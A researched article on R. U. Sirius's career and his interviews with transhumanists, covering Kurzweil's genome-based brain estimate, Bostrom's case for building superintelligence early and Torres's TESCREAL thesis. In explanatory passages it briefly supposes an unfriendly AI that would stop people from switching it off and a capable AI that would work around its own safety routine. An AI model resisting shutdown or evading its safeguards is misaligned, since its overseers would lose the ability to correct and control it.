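# R. U. Sirius's interviews with transhumanists and AI thinkers

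## Who is R. U. Sirius, and where did the interviews appear?

R. U. Sirius is the pen name of Ken Goffman, an American writer, editor and musician born in 1952. He co-founded *Mondo 2000*, a glossy Californian magazine about digital culture, and edited it from 1989 to 1993. For more than two decades he has interviewed futurists, scientists, novelists and philosophers on two podcasts and in webzines and magazines. Many of these guests were transhumanists, people who think humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Some had firm views on what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people.

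### From psychedelics to computers

Sirius came to technology through the counterculture. According to *RU Sirius*, a short biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that has him on its advisory board, he was a teenage activist with the Yippies, an American left-wing group known for political pranks. He later sang in a punk band in Rochester, New York, from 1979 to 1981. In 1984 he started *High Frontiers*, a magazine about the science and culture of hallucinogens. The media scholar Shira Chess reports in her essay *Mondo 2000* that Terence McKenna, the best-known advocate of psychedelic mushrooms, helped pay for the first issue. Timothy Leary, the psychologist most publicly associated with LSD, was part of the circle around the magazine.

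Sirius turned the magazine toward computers in 1988 and changed its name from *High Frontiers* to *Reality Hackers*. In *The Invention of Reality Hackers*, he says the change was his own idea and calls it rash, since *High Frontiers* was selling a respectable 18,000 copies. He had been reading cyberpunk, the science fiction of William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, and he thought Sterling's introduction to the anthology *Mirrorshades* described what his magazine should be about. Sterling named "mind invasion" as a central theme of the genre and listed artificial intelligence under it, next to brain-computer interfaces and drugs that act on the brain. So AI reached Sirius's pages through fiction, as one of several ways technology might alter the self, and its dangers were not the focus.

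The new name lasted two issues. Few people knew what a hacker was, and Chess says shops shelved the magazine under true crime. It became *Mondo 2000* in 1989. Alison Bailey Kennedy, who wrote as Queen Mu, published it from a large house in the Berkeley Hills and paid for almost all of it. *Freaks in the Machine*, Sirius and Chess's announcement of their joint history of the magazine, puts its peak distribution at about 100,000. Sirius left at the beginning of 1993, around the time *Wired* launched. The magazine ended in 1997 according to Chess, or in 1998 according to Vice.

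The magazine treated drugs, hacking and virtual reality as tools for changing what a mind could do. Sirius told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he saw a great opportunity for "changing what it means to be a human being." In *Mutant/Mutation/Transmutation/The Total Fucking Transmutation of Everything*, a half-joking memoir of those years, he recalls imagining a humanity free of "biological and neurological limits on what a human being can do or experience." Jokes aside, these ideas are close to the transhumanist programme.

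As early as 1991, the media scholar Vivian Sobchack attacked the magazine's posthumanism as flippant. Chess (2026), in *Ninja Hackers and Pricey Lettuce*, summarizes her charge that the writers cared less about mortal bodies and a finite earth than about mutating into "New Age Mutant Ninja Hackers." A later critic, Aragorn Eloff, a South African doctoral student in philosophy, wrote an essay for the *Mondo 2000* website. He traced a "pretty direct line" back from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, through *Wired* and an early transhumanist mailing list, to *Mondo 2000* and finally to Leary. Eloff's best evidence is *Neuropolitics*, a book that Leary wrote in prison and published in 1977, which promoted the slogan SMI2LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The book shows that Leary held several of the ideas first, but it is weaker evidence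 that Kurzweil or Bostrom got them from him.

### The terms his guests used

**Transhumanism** is a claim about what people should be free to do, and usually also about what they would be wise to do. It covers modest aids, such as a drug that sharpens memory, and extreme ones, such as ending ageing or moving a mind into a computer. Reason's *Nick Gillespie Interviews RU Sirius and Jay Cornell on Transhumanism* describes it as "radical, self-directed human evolution." Transhumanists disagree about which technology matters most. In a 2008 editorial that Weblogsky's *H+* quotes at length, Sirius included among them people who hope to abolish death, people who experiment on themselves, campaigners for digital democracy and singularitarians.

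Singularitarians expect the **singularity** and want to help bring it about safely. The word has two main senses. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized it in a 1993 essay, which argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so as a whole, people might link themselves to computers so closely that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge thought we could not predict what would happen after that, because minds we cannot understand would be making the decisions. Sirius paraphrases him as saying that these intelligences will be to ours as ours is to an ant's, but Sirius puts the AIs inside people, which fits only some of Vinge's routes.

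Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses "singularity" to mean technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life. He dates it to 2045, by which time, he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, "we'll be able to multiply our intelligence many millions fold." He expects people to merge with their machines and share in the gain, and he describes much of what he thinks will follow. Vinge uses the word for a limit on what anyone can foresee, so two guests could both say they expected the singularity and mean quite different things.

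**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as driving a car. In *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, an online discussion of their new book, Jay Cornell (2015) said that narrow AI had made "huge strides" while AGI had proved much harder. He doubted that anyone could replicate human intelligence without first understanding it, and he thought an AGI, if it came, would probably not be much like us. The discussion took place in February 2015, years before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

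**Unfriendly AI** is a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human interests. The term contrasts with "Friendly AI", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, introduced in the early 2000s. An unfriendly AI need not hate anyone or be conscious. For example, a very capable system whose only goal is to produce as much of some material as possible would have reason to take land and energy that people need, and to stop anyone from switching it off.

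An **existential risk** is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom set out the concept in 2002. It includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Possible existential risks include unfriendly AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases.

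### The podcasts

Sirius published interviews as text before he moved into audio. In June 2004 the host of *Mondo Revolution* (2004), a conversation from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), introduced him as the editor of NeoFiles, which was then a text website. A year later he moved into audio with a small podcast network, MondoGlobo. Boing Boing's *Debut of RU Sirius radio* (2005) dates the start of *The RU Sirius Show* to 8 June 2005 and the start of the *NeoFiles* show to 11 June. The first guest on *The RU Sirius Show* was Fred Burks, a former interpreter for President George W. Bush who ran a website of conspiracy theories. *NeoFiles* opened with the *New York Times* technology writer John Markoff, whose new book argued that the 1960s counterculture had shaped the personal computer.

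*NeoFiles* covered science, technology and philosophy, while *The RU Sirius Show* covered whatever interested its host. Jeff Diehl produced both. In a post also titled *The RU Sirius Show* on his San Francisco culture blog, Laughing Squid, Scott Beale names Diana Brown and Sherry Miller as occasional co-hosts. Steve Robles also filled the role. In *Junket 415*, posted in August, Beale (2005) announced another podcast on the MondoGlobo network, about local events.

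In *R U Sirius Interviews Me On Mondoglobo*, Rudy Rucker (2005) describes recording an interview at a studio in a "party-pad" in the Tenderloin, a poor district of central San Francisco, where an assistant named Jeff, evidently Diehl, also lived. Rucker is a mathematician and novelist who had worked on *Mondo 2000*, and the forty-minute interview was mostly about his novel *Frek and the Elixir*. He also recounts reminiscing with Sirius about the magazine. When Rucker said that they really had been riding a new wave of the future, Sirius pointed out that they had always said so. "Yeah," Rucker answered, "but I thought we were lying." Sirius and his guests were often old friends, which made the conversations loose.

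Both programmes were meant to be weekly. They stopped without an announcement in August 2007, after their financial backer withdrew.

### Webzines and magazines

By then Sirius had a second outlet, the webzine *10 Zen Monkeys*, which he helped Diehl and the writer Lou Cabron start in September 2006. All three had worked on an earlier site, GettingIt.com. Beale, in *10 Zen Monkeys*, describes Diehl as running the webzine and Sirius as one of several contributors. When Sirius appeared on the psychology podcast Shrink Rap Radio early in 2007, he was hosting both his own programmes, writing regularly for the webzine and about to teach an online course on Leary.

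| Outlet | Dates | Form |
|---|---|---|
| *NeoFiles* | by June 2004; podcast from June 2005 to August 2007 | text, then audio |
| *The RU Sirius Show* | June 2005 to August 2007 | audio |
| *10 Zen Monkeys* | from September 2006 | webzine |
| *H+ Magazine* | from October 2008; first run ended May 2010 | digital quarterly, then website |
| *Acceler8or* | June 2011 to November 2012 | website |
| *Mondo 2000* online | August 2017 to 2025 | blog |
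| *Mindplex* | 2020s | online magazine |

*H+ Magazine* brought him inside the organised movement, as its publisher, Humanity Plus, had until recently been the World Transhumanist Association. KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008) reported that the first issue included interviews with leading figures in longevity, neuroengineering, nanofabrication, open-source robotics and science fiction. Pete Shanks (2008), in *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, writing for a group critical of human genetic enhancement, complained about the unwieldy PDF and noted that Sirius was the main contributor as well as the editor, and that most of the content was interviews. The readership could not have been large at first. Sirius (2008), in *Humanity Plus*, his editorial for that issue, says that he liked to tell strangers he was working on a transhumanist webzine, as if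 it were "a magazine about real estate or pet monkeys," and then wait, but that nobody had yet understood him.

Sirius edited all five of the magazine's quarterly issues, and Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)* records that Betterhumans LLC took over as publisher from the second. Publication paused on 1 June 2010, which explains why summaries of his career end his editorship in May. But KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) announced a return on 20 July, with the nonprofit Humanity+ as publisher again and Sirius remaining as editor. The relaunch opened with an interview with Yudkowsky, but the announcement doesn't name the interviewer, so Sirius's editorship is not evidence that he conducted it. He had moved on by June 2011, when he started *Acceler8or*, a site that mixed the counterculture with singularitarian and transhumanist material.

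### Jay Cornell

Cornell's documented work with Sirius begins at *H+*, where Cornell was managing editor in 2009 and 2010. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Jay Cornell*, he was an early member of the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space. He was also associate publisher of *Gnosis*, a magazine about esoteric religion, for years, and turned to web work in the late 1990s. For *H+* he wrote short pieces on subjects such as ultracapacitors, drug delivery and printed tissue, and one titled "Top Five Cautions for Futurists". The biography also describes his interest in past visions of the future, especially in technologies that brought side effects instead of the expected benefits.

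Cornell and Sirius then wrote *Transcendence* (2015), an encyclopedia of transhumanism. Beale and Rucker don't mention Cornell in their accounts of the podcasts, and Beale doesn't list him as a contributor to *10 Zen Monkeys*. Sirius's regular partner during the podcast years was Diehl.

### What survives, and how much of it concerns AI

The largest body of recordings is *The R.U. Sirus* [sic] *Show* (2018), 5.4 gigabytes of audio that a user uploaded to the Internet Archive on 26 May 2018. Its description covers *The RU Sirius Show* but does not mention *NeoFiles*, the science programme. *True Mutations* (2007) is a printed collection of interviews on science, technology and consciousness. Anarchivism links to copies of all five quarterly issues of *H+*. The *Mondo 2000* site went offline in 2025, but stored copies of some of its pages can still be read.

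AI took up a small part of the interviews. The uploader of the audio gave it about seventy topic labels, including "Artificial Intelligence", entered twice, and the Philip K. Dick robot, an android in the likeness of the novelist, but not transhumanism or the singularity. Most of the other labels concern music, drugs, sex, magick, conspiracy theories and the names of writers. These labels are one listener's choices and cannot be turned into a percentage, but the guests also suggest that AI was a minor topic. When Beale listed recent guests he had enjoyed, he picked the comedian Will Franken, Trademark G of the sound-collage group the Evolution Control Committee, Larry Harvey of Burning Man, the publisher V. Vale and the writers Dave Eggers and Bucky Sinister. *NeoFiles* was more likely to cover AI, but even there the guests in the first weeks included Markoff on the history of the personal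 computer and Rucker on his novel.

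## What did his guests of 2005 to 2007 say about the future of intelligence?

The chapter titles of *True Mutations*, Sirius's printed collection, also suggest that his guests talked more about changing people than about machines that might become smarter than everyone. None of the thirty titles mentions AI, robots or the singularity, although IEET's announcement of the book promised "a technological singularity that alters not only humanity but the entire universe." One of the book's four sections is about technology and the brain, and another, "Loving the Transhuman", is about ageing, enhancement and permanent happiness. IEET also names Nick Bostrom among the people interviewed, but its contents list has no chapter with him.

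Several guests did have firm opinions about superhuman machines, but they gave them to other interviewers or put them in print.

### Rucker on what counts as a computer

Rudy Rucker's conversation with Sirius on 1 March 2007 survives in full. Rucker (2019) explains in *All the Interviews* that it began as a podcast, which Sirius had transcribed and Rucker then lightly edited. They discussed Rucker's novel *Mathematicians in Love*, whose heroes build a machine that predicts the future.

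Sirius began with a line from the book saying that many other dynamical systems can precisely model any given one. A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to fixed rules, such as the weather. Rucker called this a dream that mathematicians have every few years. If only a few patterns underlie everything, very different things must share a pattern, and a cup of tea might model a hurricane. To forecast the hurricane's path, you would put the tea into the same state as the hurricane and watch it for a minute.

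Sirius understood the idea to mean that "computation is implicit in everything" and that people learn how to use it. Rucker agreed, and credited the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In Wolfram's view, any process that obeys definite laws is a computation, whether or not it is digital. Some processes stay still, some repeat and some are a complete mess. Rucker was most interested in what he called the "gnarly" zone between repetition and mess, which included fire, plants and running water. He accepted Wolfram's claim that each of these could in principle compute anything a personal computer can.

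For the forecasting scheme to work, someone has to measure the hurricane and set the tea to match, but in a chaotic system even a tiny mismatch soon grows large enough to ruin the forecast. The tea also has to reach the matching state before the hurricane does. Rucker knew the scheme wouldn't work. He had argued in a nonfiction book, *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, that most natural processes follow fixed laws but still can't be predicted in practice. He told another interviewer in 2005 that, "just for kicks," he had set most of the novel in a world where this was false.

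Wolfram's claim also matters for machine intelligence, although neither man said so. If a brook is a universal computer, then brains don't need special hardware, and this answers one common objection to thinking machines. But the brook isn't intelligent, and the claim doesn't help with the hard part, which is finding the right computation to run.

Sirius also noted that the man who sells the prediction machine in the novel thinks "good enough is good enough." Rucker replied that computer scientists often prove a task impossible, and then someone asks for a version that works reasonably well, which turns out not to be so difficult.

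They also discussed who would control the technology. People in the novel wear cameras that upload everything they do, and the ruling party, modelled on the Bush administration, searches the data. Sirius said people were doing the National Security Agency's job for it. "The better to manipulate us," Rucker answered. Four months earlier he had told a South African interviewer that fear of universal surveillance was a "paper tiger", because he could watch the police too. The two remarks are consistent only if the public can also see the government's footage, but in the novel the party exploits the data.

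Not everything Rucker said should be treated as a forecast. Sirius asked him about his piece for the online magazine *Edge*, in which he looked forward to universal telepathy and to every object being alive. Sirius thought these were risky things to say in front of so many scientists. Rucker laughed and said that, as a science-fiction writer, he no longer had to be "reputable or responsible." He added, with a crude comparison to sheep, that most people who speculate about the future repeat whatever ideas are current.

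### What Rucker told other interviewers about AI

Sirius never asked Rucker in that interview whether machines would surpass people. Others asked him about robots and AI, and Rucker published those answers too. In November 2005 he said that good humanoid robots might take a hundred years, and he doubted that anyone needed them. He suspected that the people who wanted them were after workers they could switch off and would never have to pity. The wish for "robot slaves" seemed to him "really screwed-up." In his novels, robots that became as smart as people also became as much trouble as people.

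He was more confident about software. He expected self-driving cars, if their makers could get around the lawsuits, and computers that would understand speech and "fake something like a human personality in conversation." He wanted to give a program an enormous store of one person's writing and have it look up suitable replies. He called the result a "lifebox" and thought that a good search engine could stand in for real AI. He was right that a huge collection of human text would greatly help a machine converse, but wrong about the mechanism, since today's chatbots compose new sentences instead of looking up old ones.

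Rucker thought minds could move into computers, but he disliked the idea. He told an Italian interviewer in 2004 that biotechnology would replace machines, and that in about a hundred years people might copy a stored mind into a body grown in a tank. In 2008 he described the world of his novel *Postsingular*, in which tiny machines eat the Earth and everyone becomes a simulation, and said, "I would despise living in that kind of world."

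### Longer lives and better brains

Sirius's interview with Michael Anissimov ran in *10 Zen Monkeys* in May 2007. The published extracts are about avoiding death rather than AI, although by 2010 Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on friendly AI (Socrates, *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, 2010). *An Interview With Michael Anissimov* (Fight Aging!, 2007) quotes his case for a very long life. He asked people to imagine ten lives they might lead and then realise that they need not choose between them, because "You could live them back to back."

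Anissimov also described research on repairing the damage of ageing. The investor Peter Thiel had offered three million dollars in matching funds for it, and the Methuselah Foundation, a charity, was paying for two projects. One of them, LysoSENS, dealt with waste that the body can't break down. (Anissimov said it builds up between cells, but this kind collects inside them, in compartments called lysosomes.) The researchers assumed that for any organic material there is a microbe somewhere that can eat it. As Fight Aging! records, Anissimov said some of them had permission to collect soil from graveyards, where they might find a microbe that digests what human bodies leave behind.

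The approach came from Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who worked on AI software in the 1980s before turning to biology. He told Deigin, in *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, that he began studying ageing in his late twenties because he found that almost no other biologists were interested in it. *True Mutations* has a chapter called "Fountains of Youth" with de Grey and a "Michael Asimov", who is probably Anissimov.

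De Grey's best-known claim from those years, "We will be able to live to 1,000", is the title of an article in The Rational Argumentator's *Resources on Indefinite Life Extension*. He expected this to take successive rounds of treatment rather than a single cure. He argued in print that the first round might give people a few extra decades, during which scientists would develop a better one. Someone who always reached the next round in time would have no fixed limit on their life. Arguments for a singularity often work in a similar way, with each improvement making the next one possible. Both arguments depend on how quickly the improvements arrive. If the second round of treatments is much harder to find than the first, patients will die waiting for it. No one had yet shown even the first round working in people.

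Other guests worked on the mind itself:

| Guest | Chapter in *True Mutations* | Position in the guest's own writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ramez Naam, a computer scientist who had worked at Microsoft | "More-Than-Humanism" | Individuals and families should decide about enhancement, because bans would drive it underground |
| Wrye Sententia, co-director of the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics | "Is It Your Brain?" | People have a right to alter their own minds and a right to refuse when others want to alter them |
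| "David Pierce", probably the philosopher David Pearce | "Feeling Groovy, Forever" | Biotechnology should abolish suffering |

Naam's position comes from *More Than Human* (2005), which Danaylov (2012), in *Ramez Naam*, describes as covering the ethics, politics and economics of transhumanism. Sententia's second right had already come up at the US Supreme Court, where her centre filed a brief supporting Charles Sell, a dentist whom the government wanted to medicate by force so that he could stand trial. The principle would also apply to an employer who insisted on brain implants. It protects people from having a new technology imposed on them, but it wouldn't protect someone who refused an enhancement and then lost every job to people who had accepted it.

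### Cascio and the case for openness

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who helped found the environmental site WorldChanging, was one of the first guests on *NeoFiles*. Big Gav (2005), in *NeoFiles Interviews Jamais Cascio*, reports that Cascio talked at length about energy and had a three-point agenda of "renewables, distribution, and efficiency." The interview also covered memetic engineering, the deliberate design of ideas to spread. Cascio also appeared on *The RU Sirius Show*. A blogger who heard him there found his website and reposted his advice to journalists in *Open the Future* (2006).

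Jamais Cascio made his clearest statement about superhuman AI a month after the podcasts stopped. According to IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), he told the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that greater-than-human AI should be developed as open source, meaning anyone could inspect and reuse the work. The usual argument is that outsiders find mistakes a closed team misses, and that no company or government ends up in sole control.

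The usual reply is that openness also helps people who want to remove the safeguards. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom added that sharing results can make a race between developers closer. A developer with a large lead can stop to fix a safety problem and stay ahead, while one whose rivals have the same methods may lose the lead by stopping.

Openness also has a technical limit that was easier to overlook in 2007. Programmers can read ordinary source code and work out what it will do. A modern AI system consists mostly of numbers set by training, and publishing them doesn't explain why the system acts as it does. Cascio recognised this problem in *Facing the Age of Chaos* (2020), where he wrote that AI systems become harder to understand as they grow more complicated. Openness still limits how much power one owner can gather, but it is less effective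 for finding dangerous flaws than it was with the software of 2007.

### Bostrom on building superintelligence first

In their writings, these guests disagree mainly about where greater intelligence will come from. Naam put his hopes in improved people, and Rucker preferred biology to machines. Bostrom also supported human enhancement. He summarises his *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) as a critique of writers who thought that greater capacities and longer healthy lives would undermine human dignity. But he took machines much more seriously than most of Sirius's guests. In a 1998 paper, he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

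Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) explains why this would be dangerous. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills. Its goals would be whatever its makers gave it, so it could turn out unfriendly. His example is a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted the makers of a superintelligence to give it friendliness as its top goal. He thought a machine that truly had this goal would keep it, because a friendly agent doesn't want to become unfriendly. This only works if the makers can specify friendliness correctly and build it into the machine.

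Despite the danger, Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. He reasoned that if it is possible, somebody will build it eventually, so humanity has to take that risk at some point. He also argued that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies, mainly advanced nanotechnology used in war. Building superintelligence first would therefore leave humanity with one great danger to survive instead of two.

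Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help and an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Building superintelligence first gives an 80% chance of surviving both. Waiting gives 90% of 80%, or 72%. This assumes that the 80% stays the same however long people wait. If the extra years of safety research raised it to 90%, waiting would give 81%, slightly better than building superintelligence first. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how fast safety research improves compared with how dangerous it is to wait. The nanotechnology he feared still doesn't exist, so the years since 2003 have been less dangerous in that respect than his argument suggested.

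Naam later disputed the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people would quickly redesign itself into something far smarter. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he pointed out that a company such as Intel already combines thousands of clever people with powerful computers and uses its chips to design better chips, yet progress has been steady. The comparison is useful, but the owner of a capable AI could copy it ten thousand times overnight, which Intel can't do with its best engineer. Naam's general attitude hadn't changed much since *More Than Human*. "The future isn't set in stone!" he told Singularity Weblog, and said that its shape depends a good deal on people's choices.

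Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). This time he considered only people already alive, and left out the vast future populations that feature in much of his other work. Everyone now alive will die, mostly of ageing, and a superintelligence might prevent that. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, which makes his case for AI similar to de Grey's case for treating ageing. Unlike the 2003 paper, the new one allows for safety improving over time. In many of its models, the best course is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

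## What did Ray Kurzweil and Émile Torres tell him about AI?

Two of Sirius's later interviews, both texts rather than podcasts, deal with AI at length. He and a colleague who wrote as Surfdaddy Orca spoke to Kurzweil in two sessions after the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and *H+ Magazine* published *Ray Kurzweil: The h+ Interview* on 30 December. Almost fourteen years later, in *TESCREALism*, Sirius (2023) interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had once been a sort of transhumanist and now thought the movement's influence was dangerous.

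The Torres interview appeared in *Mindplex*, which isn't neutral on this subject. Sirius calls Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI, "the captain of the ship" there. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel contrasts his decades of work on such systems with Yudkowsky's warnings about them.

### What worried Kurzweil

Surfdaddy Orca asked Kurzweil mostly about science, including how anyone could prove that something is conscious. Sirius asked about critics and utopia, and later about films.

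Sirius began by asking Kurzweil whether any social critique had given him pause. Kurzweil named Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was too dangerous to pursue. Kurzweil shared the worry but wanted to build defences, and was working with the US Army on a rapid response to new viruses. He said scientists had needed five years to sequence HIV but could now sequence a virus in a day, so a treatment might follow within days. Moderna later designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020, but trials lasted until the end of the year, by which time more than a million people had died.

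Kurzweil proposed ethical standards in AI "for responsible practitioners." His models were the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists drew up in 1975 for experiments with recombined DNA, and similar guidelines for nanotechnology. The obvious difficulty is that irresponsible practitioners may ignore such standards. The Asilomar guidelines had force largely because the US government paid for much of the research and soon required laboratories to follow similar rules.

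Kurzweil was fairly optimistic that humanity would survive. He thought "painful episodes" were more likely than extinction, and gave the 60 million dead of the Second World War as an example. He took the danger of a war on that scale seriously, even though it would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and someone who ranks dangers by their effect on the far future could therefore rank it quite low.

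Sirius then brought up the "Rapture of the Nerds", a gibe that compares the singularity to the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven. He asked how Kurzweil's view differed from a utopia. Kurzweil replied that any distant future looks magical. If asked what they wanted, cave dwellers would request a bigger rock to keep animals out and wouldn't think to ask for a website. He also said that new technology brings new problems, and that AI is the hardest of them because there is "no purely technical solution to a so-called unfriendly AI." In his view, programmers can't make an AI safe by adding a subroutine, since its safety depends on its goals and intentions.

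Kurzweil didn't explain why this makes AI different from a virus, but the reason is fairly clear. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't study the laboratory's plans. A capable AI with bad goals could treat its own safety routine as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Kurzweil left open the problem of how to give a machine good goals, which Bostrom had raised in 2003, and Sirius didn't pursue it. He remarked that most people think of utopia as everybody feeling good. Kurzweil replied that happiness was the wrong goal and that people should aim to create things and solve problems.

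### A million lines of code

Kurzweil made his most disputed claim in reply to the science journalist John Horgan, not to a question from either interviewer. Horgan had written that emulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code. He had also debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he calls "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Kurzweil told Sirius and Surfdaddy Orca that Horgan's figure of trillions was "complete nonsense". He said the brain's design is in the genome, and the genome is small.

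| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs |
| Two bits for each pair, since there are four possibilities | 6 billion bits |
| Eight bits to a byte | 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds to 800 million |
| After compressing repeated sequences | about 50 million bytes |
| Half of that for the brain | about 25 million bytes |
| At 25 bytes a line | about 1 million lines of code |

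He added that simulations of separate brain regions pointed to roughly the same total. Some of the steps are loose, but they hardly affect the comparison with Horgan's figure, because even without compression, and with the whole genome assigned to the brain, the result is only about 30 million lines.

Kurzweil distinguished the brain's design from the far larger amount of information an adult brain holds. The cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, repeats one module about ten billion times. He estimated that the genes describing its wiring amount to a few tens of thousands of bytes. Practice then adds trillions of bytes. Similarly, an engineer can design a large memory chip without specifying everything people will store on it.

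The biologist PZ Myers attacked the same figures in August 2010, after Kurzweil repeated them in public. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers argued that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids, which he estimated Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes. Those bytes don't show what RHEB does. Biologists had to discover that by changing one protein and measuring the effect on others.

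Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain's design could be, and had never proposed to work out the brain from its genes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that he and Myers therefore agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from the genome alone. Myers (2010) was unmoved. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't tell you how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it.

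The processor comparison is weaker than it looks, because people write the games separately and Kurzweil had already set aside what a brain learns from outside. Some neuroscientists reason as he did. In *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"*, they start from about one gigabyte of genetic information and cite a result from the mathematics of complexity, which is that a process can't produce an object more complex than the program and data that define it. They conclude that the brain must be much simpler than a complete map of its connections would suggest.

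But the limit applies to everything the process uses, and an embryo uses more than DNA. It starts with a working cell, and physics and chemistry fold its proteins without the genome having to specify how. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) discusses the comparison of the genome to a recipe, which doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. A programmer simulating development would have to supply the physics and chemistry too. Kurzweil hoped to avoid most of this work by finding the brain's operating principles and building those directly. That may be possible, but the size of the genome doesn't show how hard the principles are to find.

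A later experiment illustrates both sides of the dispute. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, while the genome holds about 10^9. Genes must therefore specify rules for wiring. To test how far such rules could go, the researchers trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's connections. The generated network recognised 94% of digits without further training, compared with about 98% for the fully trained original. So a short description can produce a capable network. However, the researchers found that description by repeatedly training the large network and compressing the result, and nobody has a finished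 brain in a form that would allow this.

AI then advanced largely independently of neuroscience. Researchers trained large artificial neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and later trained them on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers. The code that defines such a network is short, but the network learns a very large set of numbers, which fits Kurzweil's distinction between design and content. But apart from some early inspiration, the design didn't come from the brain.

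Kurzweil had allowed for this in an answer that has held up better than his argument from the genome. Surfdaddy Orca asked him whether the first machine to pass the Turing test, meaning a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, would be a reverse-engineered brain. Kurzweil replied that brain research would add to a set of tools that already included neural networks, and that progress would come through "thousands of little steps."

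### Torres and the TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term **TESCREAL** for seven linked movements, including transhumanism and singularitarianism. Extropianism is an early, very optimistic form of transhumanism, and cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, and effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible. **Longtermism** is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

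Torres argues that these movements share one vision, in which people re-engineer themselves, stop dying and fill space with trillions of descendants, some of them digital. Superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to get there. Torres thinks people who want this future badly enough will neglect or harm those alive now. Torres wrote about the idea for the news site Truthdig from June 2023 and was still defending it two years later, when Midlane (2025) interviewed them for *Tribune* in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*.

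Sirius said that when he edited *H+*, people mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, and hardly mentioned sacrificing the living to "imaginary future people". Torres agreed, saying that early transhumanists had hoped to live forever themselves, and that transhumanists shifted their emphasis to the far future during the 2000s as they realised how many people it might contain.

Sirius also asked whether the thesis covered practical AI, such as systems that track the weather or help develop vaccines. Torres said it didn't, because it was meant to explain the race to AGI, which Torres attributed to profit and ideology. Microsoft and Google expected to earn billions from language models. To show the role of ideology, Torres pointed to the origins of the AI company DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had been to many transhumanist conferences, and another co-founder, Shane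 Legg, had spoken at Singularity Summits and received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute.

This is decent evidence of why DeepMind began, but weaker evidence of why the race continues, since a company with no interest in posthumans would still want a machine that could do most paid work.

### How many people believe all this?

Sirius pressed Torres hardest on this question. He said he would expect to find plenty of transhumanists and quite a few singularitarians in Silicon Valley's boardrooms, but not many people devoted to trillions of future lives. Torres conceded that many wouldn't use the word transhumanism, but said they would still support merging brains with AI and settling space. Torres suspected that "that's the water that these people swim in." This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but harder to test, because people can count as examples without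 holding the beliefs.

Sirius's main counterexample was Goertzel, whom he knew as a humanist who wanted to "lift everybody". He recalled that the people who hired him to run *H+* weren't libertarians either. Sirius was defending the man behind the magazine that published the interview, but he had a point. Torres accepted it and said the label was supposed to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, which had also become the most influential.

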